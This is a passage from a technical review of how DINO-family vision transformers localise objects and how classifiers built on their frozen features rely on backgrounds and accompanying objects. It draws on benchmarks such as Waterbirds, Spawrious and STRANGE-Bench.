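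The registers probably do not cause the decline, because it is even steeper in encoders without them. More plausibly, a large network has mostly finished summarizing the image before the last layer, and the CLS token then collects this summary from wherever the network stored it.

### Clean maps that explain little of the output

Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested whether the cleaner maps still describe how the CLS token gets its information. With registers, the output of attention for the CLS token has two main parts:

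$$o_{\text{CLS}}=\sum_{i\in\text{patches}}a_i v_i+\sum_{j\in\text{registers}}a_j v_j$$

An attention map drawn over the image shows only the weights in the first sum. Lappe and Giese set the attention to either the patches or the registers to zero in the last layer of DINOv2, and compared each restricted output with the full one on photographs from COCO. They used a measure called centred kernel alignment:

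$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\,\mathrm{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}}$$

The rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the full and restricted features of the same images, with the mean subtracted. The matrix $XX^\top$ contains the similarity of every pair of images under the full features, and $YY^\top$ contains the same for the restricted features. The score is 1 if the two matrices are equal up to scale, and lower if images that are close together under one set of features are far apart under the other.

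In ViT-S and ViT-B, the output from the patches alone matched the full output almost perfectly. The match was worse in the two larger encoders, and in ViT-G the registers alone came closer to the full output than the patches did. Lappe and Giese also trained a classifier on the full output, with one image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It did poorly when tested on the patch-only output of the two larger encoders.

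In one of Lappe and Giese's examples, ViT-G's map for a photograph looked clean, but the cosine similarity between the patches' contribution and the full output of the attention layer was −0.0092, meaning the two vectors were nearly at right angles. The size of this disconnect varied considerably between images, and for some, ViT-G attended mainly to the patches.

Removing the registers would not solve the problem, because each layer also has a *skip connection*, which adds a token's previous state to what it receives through attention. In ViT-G without registers, this previous state dominated the final CLS token, so the last attention map describes only a small change to a nearly complete summary of the image.

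Researchers have disagreed about what the registers contain. Wang, Zhang and Salzmann argued in 2024 that high-norm tokens do not depend on the image, because they are almost identical across images. Lappe and Giese found that the registers are also almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images. But a few extremely large values in each vector produce nearly all of this similarity. A normalisation step shrinks these values before attention is computed, and the rest of the vector can still carry information about the image. This account is more convincing, because registers that were the same for every image could not reproduce ViT-G's output as well as the actual registers do.

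A low share of attention on the target in ViT-G is weak evidence that its features neglect the target. Linear probe results support this. On Waterbirds, Rammohan and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 92.8% for a probe on ViT-G and 72.7% for one on ViT-S, although ViT-S has a far better attention map.

Researchers also disagree about why the maps deteriorate. Lappe and Giese suspect that large encoders have more capacity than their training objective requires. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, instead blame "lazy aggregation". They argue that the network uses irrelevant background patches as a shortcut for representing the whole image, because every token can attend to every other and the training signal is coarse. Neither explanation seems sufficient alone. Excess capacity does not explain why DeiT-S, which is small, localises badly. DINO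 ViT-S/16 has the same architecture and also learns from a signal for the whole image, yet it localises well, which lazy aggregation alone does not explain.

### Object information in the patch tokens

The CLS token summarises the whole image, so its attention is an indirect way of finding objects. Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, compared the patches with one another instead. For each head in every layer, they took the patches' queries, keys and values in turn, scaled each vector to length 1 and computed

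$$A_r=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\tilde r\,\tilde r^{\top}}{\tau}\right),\qquad r\in\{q,k,v\}$$

Each row of $A_r$ describes how similar one patch is to all the others. Patches of the same object tend to be similar, so the matrix can separate an object from its surroundings without the CLS token. The key, query and value matrices make different errors, so Rawlekar and colleagues averaged them. In one photograph, the key matrix missed part of a man, while the query and value matrices sometimes grouped background with the foreground.

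The heads were then sorted into five clusters by their averaged matrices, and the cluster with the most last-layer heads was called "object-centric". On 4,000 COCO photographs, this cluster regularly included heads from layers 8 to 10, while 4 of the 12 heads in the last layer rarely belonged to it. The selection rule favours the last layer by design, so finding most object-centric heads there means little, and their presence in earlier layers is more informative.

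An object-discovery test gives independent support. TokenCut, an earlier method, uses the keys of all last-layer heads to divide an image's patches into two groups, then draws a box around one group. A box counts as correct if its overlap with a true box is more than half of the total area the two cover. On Pascal VOC 2012 photographs, replacing TokenCut's usual input with the selected heads raised the success rate from 18.3% to 30.7% for DINOv2, and from 30.3% to 36.0% for DINOv3. Selecting heads from the last layer alone raised DINOv3's rate only to 31.4%, so most of the gain came from earlier layers.

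An object missing from the CLS token's map may therefore still be present in the patch tokens. But even the improved method failed on almost two thirds of the photographs. It also only separates foreground from background, so it could mark the cow and the man holding its rein as a single region.

### Conspicuous objects and relevant ones

Waterbirds images usually contain one prominent object, the target. Yuan and colleagues looked at photographs with two prominent objects, one of a church and a car and the other of a church and a boat. In the last layer of a small DINO encoder, nearly all heads attended to the church in both pictures.

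DenseDINO trains the same architecture with an additional loss. It picks points that appear in two crops of an image and trains the network to give matching outputs for each point, so small objects get training targets of their own. In two photographs, the resulting encoder's attention covered the car and the boat as well as the church. Two photographs are very little evidence and may not be typical, but the segmentation score on Pascal VOC, a larger test, also rose from 56.1 to 63.3. Accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly, from 70.4% to 69.7%. These results support the view that ordinary crop matching favours the most conspicuous object at the expense of others.

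DINO computes its attention maps without using labels, so in a photograph of a church and a car, a map that focuses on the church is right if the label is "church" but wrong if it is "car". High scores for small encoders on Waterbirds show that their attention closely follows the main object, which could be a disadvantage when the target is the smaller object.

The feature that matters for a task can be part of an object rather than a separate object. Rammohan and colleagues used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, for a task in which a classifier decides whether a person has blond hair. Gender is a misleading cue in this task because few of the men are blond. The attention maps settled on the person's face or lower body rather than the hair. To move them to the hair, the team had to use the labels to train a small additional network of about 3,000 parameters.

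Neither Rammohan and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues varied an object's colour to measure its effect on attention, so their work doesn't establish whether a bright colour makes attention settle on the wrong object. Rammohan and colleagues describe no case in which a red object drew attention away from an animal.

In a hypothetical photograph of a brown cow beside a red bucket, most of the attention might fall on the bucket. Its colour may not be the reason, because DINO's random colour changes make an exact shade of little use for matching crops. The bucket could still stand out through its sharp outline, smooth surface or contrast with the grass.

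Testing this would require several versions of the same photograph in which only the bucket's colour changes. If the share of attention on the bucket rose whenever it was red, colour would be the cause. If the share stayed the same when the bucket was grey or green, the cause would have to be its shape, size or position. Repeating the test with a red patch on the cow would show whether red attracts attention in general or only when it marks a separate object.

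## How much classifiers on frozen features rely on the background

An attention map cannot show whether a classifier would still label a cow correctly on a beach, so researchers test classifiers on images that pair objects with unusual backgrounds. Most of these benchmarks also control the training images, so that the background predicts the correct label during training but suggests the wrong one during testing.

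### Test sets with swapped backgrounds

ImageNet-9, from *Noise or Signal* (2020), is an exception, since its standard test does not change the training images. The test images are ImageNet photographs from nine broad classes, with their objects moved to new backgrounds. In Mixed-Same, the new background comes from another photograph of the same class. In Mixed-Rand, it comes from a random photograph, so it carries no information about the label. The *background gap* is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Both versions have the same cut edges and mismatched lighting, so the subtraction largely cancels the effect of pasting.

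Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by pasting birds from CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 species, onto scenes from the Places dataset. *Just Train Twice* (2021) explains that seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as water birds, and all other species as land birds. The water scenes are oceans and lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird has the matching background, compared with 50% in the test set.

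In Waterbird200, a classifier learns all 200 species from the original CUB photographs and then has to identify them against misleading backgrounds. *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (2023) had already proposed testing fine-grained classifiers on a different distribution of backgrounds from the one used in training.

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) designed *Spawrious* to be harder than a choice between two classes, where a guess is right half the time. They generated about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of scene with Stable Diffusion, and discarded those in which a captioning program found no dog. In the one-to-one version, each breed appears in its own scene in 97% or 87% of its training pictures, depending on the subset, and in a scene shared by all breeds in the rest. At test time, every breed appears in a scene that belonged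 to another breed in training. In the hard variant, for example, bulldogs are mostly in the jungle in training but in the mountains, previously the dachshunds' scene, at test time.

The many-to-many version pairs groups of breeds with groups of backgrounds. In its hard variant, the training pictures show bulldogs and dachshunds only on beaches and in snow, and labradors and corgis only in mountains and deserts. The test pictures swap the backgrounds of the two groups. A classifier could use the background to choose the group and the dog's appearance only to choose the breed within it. It would then make no mistakes in training but get every test picture wrong.

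*MetaShift* (2022) sorts ordinary photographs into 12,868 sets by class and context. The most common task built from it is telling cats from dogs, but papers set it up differently. *HSFM* (2026) trains on 611 photos of cats on sofas or beds and 512 of dogs on benches or bikes, then tests on both animals with shelves in the background. Rammohan and colleagues train on indoor cats and outdoor dogs and test on outdoor cats and indoor dogs, while *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* describes a test set with only indoor scenes. Two scores labelled "MetaShift" may therefore come from different tests. Rammohan and colleagues also assembled MetaShift Animals, which has eight classes and tests each one only in contexts absent from that class's training images.

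### How a high average hides a failing group

Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, and only 56 show water birds on land. The other group sizes in this table are estimates based on the 95% rule. The test shares are calculated on the assumption that the test set has the same mix of land and water birds as the training set.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|
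| Land birds on land | 3,490 | 73% | 38% |
| Land birds on water | 185 | 4% | 38% |
| Water birds on water | 1,065 | 22% | 12% |
| Water birds on land | 56 | 1% | 12% |

Average accuracy weights each group's accuracy by its share of the data. A classifier that used only the background would be right in the first and third groups and wrong in the other two. Its average accuracy would be 95% with the training proportions and 50% with the test proportions, and its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

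If a classifier is right 60% of the time on water birds on land and always right on the other groups, its errors lower average accuracy by 0.4 × 1.2%, or half a percentage point, when the groups are weighted in their training proportions. In the test proportions, the same errors lower it by almost five points. Averages from two papers are comparable only if both weight the groups in the same way.

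When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard convolutional network on Waterbirds, it reached 97.3% average accuracy on data with the same group proportions as the training set, but 60.0% on the worst group. It classified the training images perfectly in every group, so training accuracy would not have revealed the problem. When they stopped training early, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was only 6.7%. Both figures are close to those of a classifier that ignores the bird.

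Relying on the background is also the best policy on such training data. Suppose the bird's appearance $z$ and the background $s$ give independent evidence about the class. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{water bird}\mid z,s)}{P(\text{land bird}\mid z,s)}=\frac{P(\text{water bird})}{P(\text{land bird})}\cdot\frac{P(z\mid\text{water bird})}{P(z\mid\text{land bird})}\cdot\frac{P(s\mid\text{water bird})}{P(s\mid\text{land bird})}$$

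Water birds are about 3.3 times rarer than land birds, so the first factor is 1/3.3. For a land background, the last factor is 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. Water birds on land, the rarest group, therefore need the strongest evidence from their appearance, which must favour "water bird" by more than 62 to 1. For land birds on water, the appearance needs to favour "land bird" by only about 6 to 1.

A linear probe only approximates this rule, but the rule shows how worst-group accuracy can rise while the weight of the background stays the same. If an encoder's features represent birds more clearly, more birds pass the 62-to-1 threshold. High worst-group accuracy therefore does not prove that the features contain little information about the background, or that the probe ignores it.

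### Four encoders on the same tests

Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann (2025) trained linear probes on four frozen ViT-B encoders in *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models*. CLIP was trained on images and captions, MoCo-v3 with a contrastive loss, and EVA-02 with a combination of methods. The scores are average accuracies in per cent. Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds, and CUB have no deliberately misleading backgrounds.

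| Encoder | Spawrious | Waterbirds | Stanford Dogs | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 78.1 | 95.5 | 88.6 | 90.2 | 83.0 |
| CLIP | 50.4 | 86.0 | 76.9 | 77.5 | 78.7 |
| EVA-02 | 50.1 | 90.4 | 82.6 | 84.0 | 81.7 |
| MoCo-v3 | 35.8 | 74.3 | 72.3 | 43.7 | 76.5 |

The best and worst encoders differ by 6.5 points on ImageNet and by 42 on Spawrious. DINOv2 beats EVA-02 by 6 points on Stanford Dogs and by 28 on Spawrious, a much larger lead than you would expect from its advantage at recognising dogs.

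A probe on MoCo-v3 features classifies 120 dog breeds with 72.3% accuracy, yet the Spawrious probe on the same features is right only about a third of the time with just four breeds. The features evidently contain much information about breed, but the Spawrious probe relied on the background instead. The images that Cazenavette and colleagues synthesised to stand in for the training set also suggest this.

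The Waterbirds result for MoCo-v3 is harder to interpret because the model's features describe birds poorly (43.7% on CUB). If the test set has the same proportion of land birds as the training set, always answering "land bird" would score about 77%, more than MoCo-v3's probe.

The DINOv2 figures seem reliable. The pairings of breed and scene that Cazenavette and colleagues describe match the hard one-to-one variant of Spawrious, on which Rammohan and colleagues independently measured 78.8% accuracy for DINOv2 ViT-B. On Waterbirds, Rammohan and colleagues report an average accuracy of 94.4% for the same encoder and a worst-group accuracy of 84.0%. The worst-group accuracy corresponding to the 95.5% in the table is probably lower by a similar amount.

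However, the comparison cannot show why DINOv2 does better. The four encoders differ in training data as well as loss, and Oquab and colleagues distilled DINOv2's ViT-B from a much larger network.

### Larger encoders and larger images

Rammohan and colleagues ran the same kind of probe on four sizes of DINOv2, using the whole image. They used the hard variants of Spawrious, where each group is one breed in one location.

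| Test | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average | 88.7 | 94.4 | 96.9 | 97.8 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 72.7 | 84.0 | 89.3 | 92.8 |
| Spawrious one-to-one, average | 80.5 | 78.8 | 80.8 | 87.8 |
| Spawrious many-to-many, average | 66.6 | 73.4 | 81.9 | 79.7 |
| MetaShift cats and dogs, worst group | 56.0 | 68.2 | 79.2 | 76.8 |
| MetaShift Animals, worst class | 63.2 | 70.3 | 75.9 | 75.9 |

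Classifiers rely less on the background when the frozen features come from a larger encoder, which is the opposite of the trend in the attention maps. The gains are largest between ViT-S and ViT-L, and ViT-G does slightly worse than ViT-L on two of the tests.

Accuracy on the worst groups in Spawrious remains weak at every model size that Rammohan and colleagues report. From ViT-S to ViT-G, it rises only from 71.7% to 77.7% in the one-to-one version, and it rises from 25.0% to 52.4% in the many-to-many version. Even with ViT-G, which has 1.1 billion parameters, the classifier misclassifies nearly half the pictures for some combination of breed and place, although its average accuracy is close to 80%.

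The design of the many-to-many test accounts for much of this. In Waterbirds, 5% of the training images show a bird against the background typical of the other class, which discourages the probe from relying on the background. The many-to-many training set has no such mismatched images, so training doesn't favor the dog over the scene as a way to tell the two pairs of breeds apart.

Image resolution also affects accuracy. Rammohan and colleagues repeated the probes for the three smaller encoders with every image enlarged from 224 to 518 pixels, and scores rose in all 15 combinations of encoder and test set. Enlarging an image adds no detail, but it spreads the same animal over about five times as many patches. For ViT-S on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.7% to 81.6%, more than half the gain from switching to ViT-B, which has four times as many parameters. Some of the apparent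 background bias in small encoders may therefore come from representing the animal with too few patches.

### Two hundred species instead of two

On Waterbird200, DINOv2 looks much less robust. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* reports that a classifier on the frozen ViT-B named the species correctly in 89.2% of ordinary CUB photographs and 76.6% of those with misleading backgrounds. Fine-tuning the encoder on CUB raised accuracy to 91.6% on the ordinary photographs but lowered it to 68.4% on those with misleading backgrounds.

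The fine-tuned encoder thus drops 23 points, while the frozen one drops about 13. Fine-tuning gained 2.4 points on familiar backgrounds but lost 8.2 on new ones, which suggests that the encoder had learned the habitats of the birds in its training photographs. On Waterbirds itself, fine-tuned DINOv2 did better than earlier methods designed for robustness, so the loss on new backgrounds is easy to miss in a test with two classes.

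Damaged images probably don't explain the drop, because a classifier that received only the bird's pixels lost less than three points between the two test sets.

A misleading background does more harm when there are more classes, for several reasons. With two classes, mistaking a gull for a pelican does not affect accuracy because both are water birds, but with 200 it is an error. The correct species also has to outscore 199 others, some of which differ from it only in the colour of a wing bar or the shape of a bill. If a new background shifts the feature vector by $u$, the lead of the correct class $c$ over a rival $r$ changes by $(w_c-w_r)\cdot u$. A small change is enough to reverse a narrow lead, and having more similar rivals makes it more likely that one of them will overtake the correct class. Finally, each species has fewer training photographs than a class that pools dozens of species,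 so the trained classifier is more likely to retain chance associations with a particular pond or branch.

These scores are averages over all birds, whereas Waterbirds results are usually for the worst group. The fall from 89.2% to 76.6% is therefore not directly comparable with ViT-B's 84.0% on Waterbirds.

### Removing the object or its surroundings

Cadet, Aloufi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating The Robustness of Self-Supervised Representations to Background/Foreground Removal*, used the Segment Anything Model, which outlines objects, to make two versions of each image, one with only the target and one with everything else. They then cross-validated linear probes on each version of two labelled image datasets, CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101. The scores below are accuracies in per cent, with all classes weighted equally.

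| Encoder | CIFAR-100: whole | target only | background only | Caltech-101: whole | target only | background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-G | 86 | 74 | 31 | 97 | 96 | 89 |
| SwAV | 65 | 57 | 30 | 91 | 87 | 72 |
| MAE | 46 | 36 | 19 | 69 | 71 | 37 |
| Network trained with labels | 59 | 54 | 28 | 93 | 89 | 75 |

SwAV learns by assigning crops of an image to matching clusters. Both SwAV and the network trained with labels are convolutional networks far smaller than ViT-G, so the table does not isolate the effect of the training method.

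On Caltech-101, a classifier using DINOv2's features identified 89% of the objects from pictures with the object removed. This is the clearest sign in these studies that the features hold a lot of context. But the shape of the hole may reveal the object, such as a guitar, and Cadet and colleagues suspect that the backgrounds in this dataset vary too little within each class. On CIFAR-100, DINOv2 led SwAV by 17 points with the target alone but by only one point with the background alone, so its advantage there came almost entirely from the target.

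Cadet and colleagues also note that nearly every encoder did better on full images than on objects with the background removed, and infer that the probes use context. That is plausible, but removing the background could also lower accuracy for other reasons. Inaccurate segmentation can cut off part of the object, especially in CIFAR-100's tiny images, and an object on a blank background is an unusual input for any of these encoders.

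They compared the features themselves with two measures. *Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the features of one version that correlates as strongly as possible with a weighted sum of the features of the other. It then repeats the search among sums uncorrelated with those already found, and the mean of the squared correlations gives the score:

$$\rho_1=\max_{a,b}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xa,\,Yb),\qquad R^2_{\text{CCA}}=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i^2$$

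The rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the features of two versions of the same pictures, and $p$ is the number of pairs of sums. CCA gives every direction in the features equal weight, however little the pictures vary along it. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which Lappe and Giese used for attention outputs, compares the similarities between pictures, so the directions with the most variation dominate. If one strong direction out of 100 matched perfectly between the two versions and the other 99 were unrelated, CCA would be 0.01, but CKA could be close to 1.

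CKA and CCA give different results for DINOv2. On Caltech-101, its CKA scores exceeded 0.64 for every pair of image versions and reached 0.77 between the background and a circular cut-out of the image's centre, but that pair scored much lower on CCA. DINOv2's features for the object and its surroundings likely share a few strong directions, probably related to the class, but differ in finer details.

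On CIFAR-100, the CCA similarity between features of whole pictures and isolated targets ranged from 0.24 for MAE to 0.40 for the network trained with labels. DINOv2's pattern of similarities was closer to the labelled network's than to SwAV's or MAE's. In MAE's features, more than 80% of a picture's nearest neighbours came from the same version (whole pictures were mostly near other whole pictures, for example), compared with only about 40% for whole pictures and isolated targets in DINOv2. DINOv2 therefore often places a whole picture near pictures with the background removed, as features that follow the target should.

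### How robust DINOv2 is

DINOv2's least favorable result comes from ImageNet-9. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* reports a background gap of 6.0 points for ViT-B and 5.3 for ViT-L, compared with 4.7 for a large convolutional network trained with labels using a modern recipe. DINOv2 ViT-L thus gained more from a helpful background than the convolutional network did, but it was still more accurate on pictures with random backgrounds, at 90.2% compared with 87.4%. That accuracy is more relevant than the gap when choosing an encoder for photographs from unfamiliar places, though the gap is more relevant to studying background bias.

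Pasting may also make Waterbirds too easy, because an unnatural edge could make the bird stand out from any scene. It cannot explain the difference between groups, though, since every bird in the set is a cut-out. The birds are also mostly near the centre, and Lynch and colleagues used the words "close up" in every prompt to their image generator. On MetaShift's unedited photographs of cats and dogs, the probe on DINOv2 ViT-S scored 56.0% in the worst group, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

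The labels and groups of Waterbirds have flaws. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also tests on a version with corrected labels, and reports that worst-group accuracy fell for most methods when the mix of species within the minority group changed. A difference of one or two points between encoders on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one relies less on the background.

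DINOv2 may also have trained on photographs like those in CUB, or even the same ones, because its web images resemble curated collections. This exposure would not have given it the labels, but it could have improved the features that separate species and raised the score in every group. It is a poor explanation for the lead on Spawrious, whose images were made with an image generator only weeks before DINOv2's release.

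The probe's training set matters at least as much as the encoder. Rammohan and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on the many-to-many version of Spawrious. In the *zero-shot* test, which uses no training pictures, OpenCLIP matched each picture to the closest phrase, such as "a photo of a corgi", and was right 92.4% of the time. A linear probe on the same encoder, trained on the biased pictures, scored 50.6%. The encoder could tell the breeds apart in these scenes, but the probe still learned to rely on the backgrounds. CLIP's 50.4% in the comparison of encoders is therefore weak evidence that its features lack information about the dog.

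The result was the opposite on Waterbirds, where the zero-shot classifier scored 46.9% in the worst group and the probe scored 69.2%. The phrase "a photo of a waterbird" may match pictures of water, in which case the bias comes from the wording. DINOv2 has no text encoder and cannot be tested zero-shot, so its published scores nearly always reflect both the encoder and whatever the probe learned from a biased training set.

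A low score on MetaShift Animals can have several causes. The training set has 1,188 pictures of horses and 57 of zebras, so the worst-scoring class may just be a rare one. The contexts include people, ropes and umbrellas as well as walls and water, so a classifier that fails when the context changes may have relied on an object beside the animal rather than on the scene behind it.

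## When accompanying objects stand in for the target

If a classifier relies on the man holding a cow's rein to recognize the cow, a test that replaces only the field behind them may not reveal it, because the man stays in the picture. A program that separates foreground from background would usually keep him too. Finding this kind of bias requires tests that change the objects that appear with the target.

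A linear probe can learn from its training labels to rely on accompanying objects. If cows in the training photographs often stand near horses and almost never near toilets, a horse can raise the probe's score for "cow" and a toilet can lower it. The probe may then predict "cow" for a photograph that has a horse but no cow, or miss a cow that stands beside a toilet.

### How typical a pair of objects is

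To test for what they call typicality bias, Gairola and colleagues needed a number for how strongly two kinds of object go together. They used *normalised pointwise mutual information* (NPMI). If $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ are the shares of images that contain each kind of object, and $p(a,b)$ is the share that contains both, then

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(a,b)=\frac{\log\dfrac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}}{-\log p(a,b)}$$

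The fraction inside the logarithm is how often the two appear together divided by how often they would by chance. Suppose a collection of 100,000 photographs has 2,000 with cows, 3,000 with horses and 3,000 with laptops. By chance, cows would appear with horses in 60 photographs and with laptops in 60. If cows and horses actually appear together in 240, the ratio is 4 and the NPMI is 1.39/6.03 = 0.23. If cows and laptops appear together in only 6, the ratio is 0.1 and the NPMI is −2.30/9.72 = −0.24.

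The denominator makes scores for rare and common objects comparable. Two kinds of object that always appear together have $p(a,b)=p(a)=p(b)$, so the numerator equals the denominator and the NPMI is 1, whether they appear in ten photographs or ten thousand. Independent objects score 0, and the score approaches −1 for objects that never appear together.

Gairola and colleagues calculated the normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) of every pair among COCO's 80 object categories, using 117,266 training photographs. Five people who saw only the category names ranked 200 pairs by how often the two things occur together in real scenes. Their rankings followed much the same order as the NPMI scores (a rank correlation of 0.81).

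### COCO photographs and generated scenes

For each target category, the 20% of eligible companions with the highest NPMI count as typical, and the 20% with the lowest count as atypical. A photograph from COCO's validation set belongs to the typical split if it shows the target with at least one typical companion and no atypical ones. The rule is reversed for the atypical split. Unusual pairs are rare in photographs, so the splits contain only 465 typical and 389 atypical images. They cover 64 of the 80 categories, and 28 of these have fewer than three atypical images.

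Almost half of all possible pairs never appear together in the validation set. To test these as well, Gairola and colleagues generated STRANGE-Bench, a set of 5,523 scenes, each with a target and zero to five companions. A sampling program chooses companions that are either typical or atypical for the target and, where possible, for one another. A language model usually plans where the objects go and writes a caption, and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large renders the scene. Object-finding programs then screen out scenes that lack a requested object or contain an unrequested one. After these checks and a final step to balance group sizes, 44.6% of the rendered scenes remained.

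When typical and atypical scenes have the same number of accompanying objects, the median share of the image that an object covers differs by less than 0.7 percentage points between them. Larger accompanying objects are therefore unlikely to explain a difference in scores.

### DINOv3 among unusual companions

Gairola and colleagues trained a linear probe on frozen DINOv3 ViT-B features to list which of the 80 categories a COCO photograph contains. They scored it with F1, which counts correct labels ($TP$), false alarms ($FP$) and missed objects ($FN$) over all images:

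$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

On the COCO photographs, the probe scored 71.8 out of 100 with typical companions and 63.2 with atypical ones. On the generated scenes with up to four companions, it averaged 63.5 with typical companions and 39.6 with atypical ones.

They also fine-tuned the whole encoder on COCO. The table compares the fine-tuned classifier with the object detector Co-DINO, which is not a DINO encoder. The detector's scores are average precision values, which also depend on how well its boxes fit the objects. In the row without companions, "typical" means a natural background and "atypical" means an unusual one.

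| Companions | DINOv3 fine-tuned, typical (F1) | DINOv3 fine-tuned, atypical (F1) | Co-DINO, typical (AP) | Co-DINO, atypical (AP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| 1 | 91.0 | 79.2 | 90.5 | 87.0 |
| 2 | 89.2 | 64.2 | 87.3 | 79.0 |
| 3 | 88.3 | 54.0 | 86.9 | 78.4 |
| 4 | 88.6 | 48.0 | 85.5 | 77.3 |

The fine-tuned DINOv3 classifier did as well on unusual backgrounds as on natural ones, but its score fell to 48.0 when four atypical objects accompanied the target. Four typical objects barely lowered the score, so the number of objects cannot explain the drop.

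The generated scenes do not completely separate objects from backgrounds. A request for a traffic light and a bed, for example, tends to produce a bedroom, so an unusual accompanying object often brings an unusual background with it. Background alone is still a poor explanation for the fine-tuned model's drop in performance, because an unusual background did not hurt performance when the target was alone. It could matter only if unusual backgrounds became harmful once other objects were present.

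The linear probe, which is closer to the usual way of using a DINO encoder, gives a less clear result. An unusual background alone lowered its score by 10.8 points, so the results with frozen features do not support the conclusion that backgrounds are harmless. The gap grew to 37.2 points with four companions, so companions probably matter here too. Some of the 10.8 points may come from object size, because the lone objects covered about 3 percentage points more of the image on natural backgrounds.

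A classifier could also rely on the usual arrangement of two objects, such as a rider above a horse. Gairola and colleagues found no measurable effect of this in the probe. Across 86 pairs, the rate at which the probe recognised the target had a correlation of −0.09 (95% interval −0.26 to 0.09) with how much the pair's arrangement varies in COCO.

### Whether the classifier misses the target

With four companions, the target is only one of five objects that count equally towards F1, so a score of 48.0 does not mean that the classifier misses the target in half the scenes. The companions are usually atypical for one another as well, so F1 alone cannot show whether the errors concern the cow or the toilet beside it. If the classifier raised no false alarms, a score of 48.0 would mean that it found about 32% of all the objects. With false alarms, it must have found more.

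To check whether the generated pictures were at fault, Gairola and colleagues showed people 100 scenes of a lone object in a natural setting and 100 scenes from a set designed to combine objects that never appear together in COCO's training photographs. People listed everything they could identify, without knowing which object was the target. They named the target in 98.3% of the lone-object scenes and 97.3% of the combined scenes. On the same pictures, the fine-tuned DINOv3 classifier's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 67.0%.

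This is strong evidence that the targets were recognisable and that the classifier was missing them. It does not show that unusual accompanying objects caused the whole 31-point fall, because the check had no scenes with typical ones, and any accompanying object might distract the classifier. The table suggests that this general effect is small, since two typical objects lowered F1 by only about two points. The check also used an earlier, more lightly filtered version of the benchmark, and no one has run the same comparison on the frozen probe in this study.

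The classifier reports an object only if its score is at least 0.5, while people use no such fixed rule. A cow beside a toilet may score 0.4, which counts as a miss even though "cow" still ranks above nearly every absent category. A lower cut-off might recover some of these targets but would also raise the number of false alarms. The fall in recall therefore reflects how the classifier behaves with this cut-off and does not show that the features have lost information about the target.

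The gap also appears in real photographs, so it is not confined to one image generator. It is smaller on COCO than on STRANGE-Bench, at 8.6 points for the probe and 5.5 points for the fine-tuned model. Photographs with unusual accompanying objects may also be harder for other reasons, such as clutter or smaller objects, which the generated scenes control better.

### What the classifier learned from COCO

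COCO's training photographs provided the classifier's labels and also determined which object pairs counted as typical. A classifier trained on them will learn that toasters accompany microwaves, and that association will improve its test score. The gap could therefore come largely from the labelled data and little from DINOv3's own training.

Results on Objects365, another collection of labelled photographs, suggest that associations specific to COCO matter. When Gairola and colleagues sorted the Objects365 images by COCO's NPMI, the fine-tuned classifier had a gap of 13.8 points. When they recalculated NPMI from Objects365 itself, the gap was 7.9 points. The two splits contain partly different images, so the comparison is inexact. The smaller gap may reflect associations common to both collections.

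The probe's training data also explain most of its gap on the generated scenes. Gairola and colleagues pasted extra objects into the training photographs, favouring unusual pairings, and trained a new probe on the same frozen encoder. The gap fell from 23.9 points to 6.0, so about three quarters of it depended on how the probe had learned to use the features. Gairola and colleagues suggest that the remaining 6.0 points may reflect associations that a linear classifier cannot separate from the target. Better training images might still reduce the gap further.

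Co-DINO was also trained on COCO, yet it lost only about 8 points with four atypical companions. Its scores are not directly comparable with F1, but the contrast is large, and the form of the labels is a likely reason. A detector's training labels include a box for each object, so they distinguish the toaster from the microwave beside it. An image classifier receives only the list "toaster, microwave", and can lower its training loss by using either object as evidence for both labels.

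### Results for DINO and DINOv2

Most of these experiments use DINOv3, but Gairola and colleagues also found typicality bias in linear COCO probes trained on the original DINO and DINOv2. With ViT-B encoders, the average gap on STRANGE-Bench was 19.3 points for DINO, 21.5 for DINOv2 and 23.9 for DINOv3.

The gap grew with the amount of pretraining data, which is a good reason not to expect more data alone to remove the bias. This does not show that the data caused the increase, because the three encoders also differ in training method. A small gap can also come from poor scores in both conditions, so DINO's gap of 19.3 does not make it the best choice for recognising objects that appear alongside unusual ones.

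Model size has a clearer effect within the DINOv3 family. From ViT-S to the larger ViT-H+, the gap fell from 28.1 to 19.8 points, and F1 on the set built from objects that never appear together in COCO rose from 19.0 to 52.8. Probes on larger DINOv2 encoders were also more robust to misleading backgrounds.

### Object coupling

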